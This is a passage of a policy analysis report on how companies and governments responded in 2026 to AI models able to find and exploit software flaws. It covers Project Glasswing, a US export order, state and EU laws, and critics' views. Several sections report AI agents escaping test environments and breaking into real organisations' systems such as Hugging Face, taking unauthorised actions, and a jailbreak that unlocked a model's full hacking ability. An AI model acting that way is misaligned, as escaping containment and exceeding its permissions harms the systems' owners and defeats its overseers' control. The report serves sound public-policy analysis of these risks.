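| 2 June | US order invites developers to show the government their models before release | Demonstrated capability | Only on federal agencies |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | A way round a model's safeguards | Yes, until 30 June |
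| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies urge leaders to patch faster and replace old systems | Forecast | No |
| By August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Test incidents | No |
| 27 August | Open letter calls for a surge in cyber defence | Forecast and a test incident | No |
| 29 September | Six AI companies agree to internal controls, audits and board oversight | Not clear | No |
| November | Britain allocates £130 million to AI defences | Forecast | Only on the government |
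| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Forecast of misuse | No |

The companies and governments in the table all acted without waiting for a catastrophe, which sets AI hacking apart from leaded petrol and asbestos. Of the events that prompted them to act, the closest to actual harm was the series of test incidents in the summer, when models broke into real organisations' systems.

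### Mythos Preview for defenders

The companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing mostly build or protect widely used software. Anthropic (2026) named 11 partners at the launch in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also promised the participants $100 million of free use.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

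Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the model found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

The projects' developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some of the developers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code were much quicker, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public.

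Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because developers were still early in the 90 days they usually have before a flaw becomes public. But its ledger still listed few fixes in November, so the project seems to have helped large companies much more than small open-source projects.

*Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (flyingpenguin, 2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing no steps to reproduce its results. Anthropic nevertheless expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations while preparing to sell shares at a valuation near a trillion dollars. The review also argues that cheap public models can find the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, keeping Mythos Preview private did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, but it could still have stopped them from turning flaws into exploits, a task where the model's lead over earlier ones was much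 larger.

### How long the restrictions lasted

In its May update, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Defenders had a head start of nine weeks, which is less than the 90 days developers customarily get to fix a flaw. A developer who learned of a flaw on the first day could therefore have still been working on it, within the deadline, when Fable came out.

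The safeguards also caused trouble for legitimate users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests made to the new model, and changed course within days when people objected. A security tester who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may wrongly conclude that a program is safe.

OpenAI also limited access to some of its models. In June it announced an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, and offered more governments and institutions "trusted access" to such models. WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* describes a companion project, Patch the Planet, to repair open-source software.

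The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra was the main test of OpenAI's capability thresholds. Under the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In August OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By December the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at hacking, with safeguards in place. The threshold led to a delay and more safeguards but did not prevent the release of this ability, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

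Test incidents led to more expensive changes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company gives up income when it stops developing new features, so this is better evidence of concern than a public statement.

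Keeping a model from the public may stop criminals from using it, but it does not address the risks of using the model inside the company, and it cannot stop the model from escaping from a test. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a more capable model it called "Model 2", but its staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being used to evaluate a model that OpenAI had not released.

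On 30 November Amodei announced changes aimed at both dangers. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

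Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate did not include the pause on releases, which could give defenders more time, but only until another company releases a model equally good at hacking. In May it had taken about a month for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to come close to Mythos Preview.

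### The US order that lasted 18 days

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces his administration's change of course to models that could find security flaws, starting with Mythos Preview. Officials met with banks in April. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the government agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The government had made its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before Mythos Preview, so that model can explain only why the testing expanded.

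Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the signing because he did not like the text. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licences. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, had argued for a voluntary scheme and a shorter examination period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

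The order binds federal agencies. They had 30 days to improve their own defences and to set up a clearing house where government and industry could check reported flaws and decide which to patch first. Project Glasswing had shown that the bottleneck for defenders was now checking and prioritising flaws rather than finding them.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence after all. Anthropic now needed permission before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

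The trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking ability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted Anthropic's reply that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written evidence. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) identifies Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, as a source of the findings, and reports that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before.

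On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again after two weeks without it. Fortune (2026) reported that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that the department had the legal power to do this. In three opinions since 2009, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

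The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the demand was technically impossible. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a hacker who wants to exploit it both first have to ask the model to find it. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could close such a gap only by letting similar requests through openly or by removing much of Fable's ability to write code. That is probably too strong, because a company can check who is asking and give verified defenders more access. But such checks would not have satisfied an order that depended on nationality.

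The June order is the clearest case of a government restricting a model because of a demonstration, and it went badly because officials were unprepared. They had no agreed test for the jailbreak, published no end date, and cut off defenders along with everyone else. A demonstrated weakness in a newly released model may still have justified a short pause, but outsiders cannot tell without the evidence Amazon and the officials had.

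By August the administration had returned to voluntary measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework that the June order had called for. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but that officials have not clearly defined either term. The developer's own staff would have limited access to a model while the government examines it, which could reduce the risk from internal use, but only for 30 days.

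On 29 September, six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement with Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Laws written before the demonstrations

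Three of the four main laws on frontier models predate Mythos Preview, so its demonstrations cannot have caused them.

| Law | Adopted or signed | In effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers have protection |
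| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53's supporters had little evidence of serious harm from AI hacking, and Anthropic had not yet disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign. California, New York and the European Union therefore all legislated largely in response to theoretical warnings, which suggests that governments do not always dismiss them.

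The state laws mostly impose what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, such as requirements to publish plans and report incidents. They should help the public learn about dangerous capabilities, but reporting a break-in within 72 hours does not prevent it. Illinois's law is the only one of the four that lawmakers completed after April 2026, so the demonstrations could have influenced it, but the timing does not show that they did.

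The EU law is much stronger. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If it does, the incidents will have changed how a regulator uses its powers, though they came too late to influence the law itself. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore these tests. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model until the developer puts it on the market.

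The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. By early December there were three major proposals for a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to the AI news site Transformer:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
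- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

All three would also let the government block dangerous models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. The NCSC expects open-weight models to approach the hacking ability of today's best models during 2027.

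### Advice and money for defenders

The Five Eyes agencies' warning of 22 June came with advice for business leaders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) recommends disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting who has access, and rehearsing for a break-in. The advice was voluntary, and the agencies acknowledged that it was not new. CyberScoop reported that they also expected the best models' hacking abilities to become widely available within the year despite companies' restrictions. If they were right, restricting models could only allow more time for repairs.

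OpenAI's open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, similarly argued that defenders had "a limited window" before AI attacks became far more common. It called for every organisation to treat security as an emergency, governments to pay for defences at hospitals and water companies, and AI companies to provide money, training and access to their models.

OpenAI had published its full report on the Hugging Face attack the day before. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part, according to an independent assessment described by TechInformed. The letter contained no deadlines, binding commitments, sums of money or requests that any company hold back a model. Its main remedy was for more people to use AI, which suits companies that sell it, although the NCSC, which does not sell AI, also wants defenders to use more of it.

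As Martin reported in November, the British government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. Officials extended an earlier trial, planned to last four weeks, to government systems in daily use, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

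The government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable when insecure products lead to break-ins. This could matter more than the new centre, because it addresses the L0pht hackers' 1998 complaint about software companies' incentives. AI may have made the question more urgent, but the NCSC was already asking for stronger commercial incentives in 2025.

### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

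People on both sides of the regulation debate criticised the unpublished August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it. They would disagree about what the rules should contain, but all have good reason to want them published, which could be done without revealing the details of the hacking tests.

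Other critics think the companies are protecting their own position. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's call to slow down "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier against competitors. Amodei now proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of the most advanced models. The last two would restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals first, which counts against Trent's view. But audits and in-house evaluators would cost small companies a larger share of their income. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage for large companies by exempting small developers until their models reached a set level of ability.

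In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei says AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't really argue for it.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem for both sides. According to Nolan's sources, the August framework appears to leave them out. People who want more control point out that it misses the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

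The autumn's attacks support the first complaint. Many of the hackers CrowdStrike tracks use older open-weight models, which none of the 2026 restrictions covered. Measures that help a small company or a volunteer developer install a patch are more useful against these attacks.
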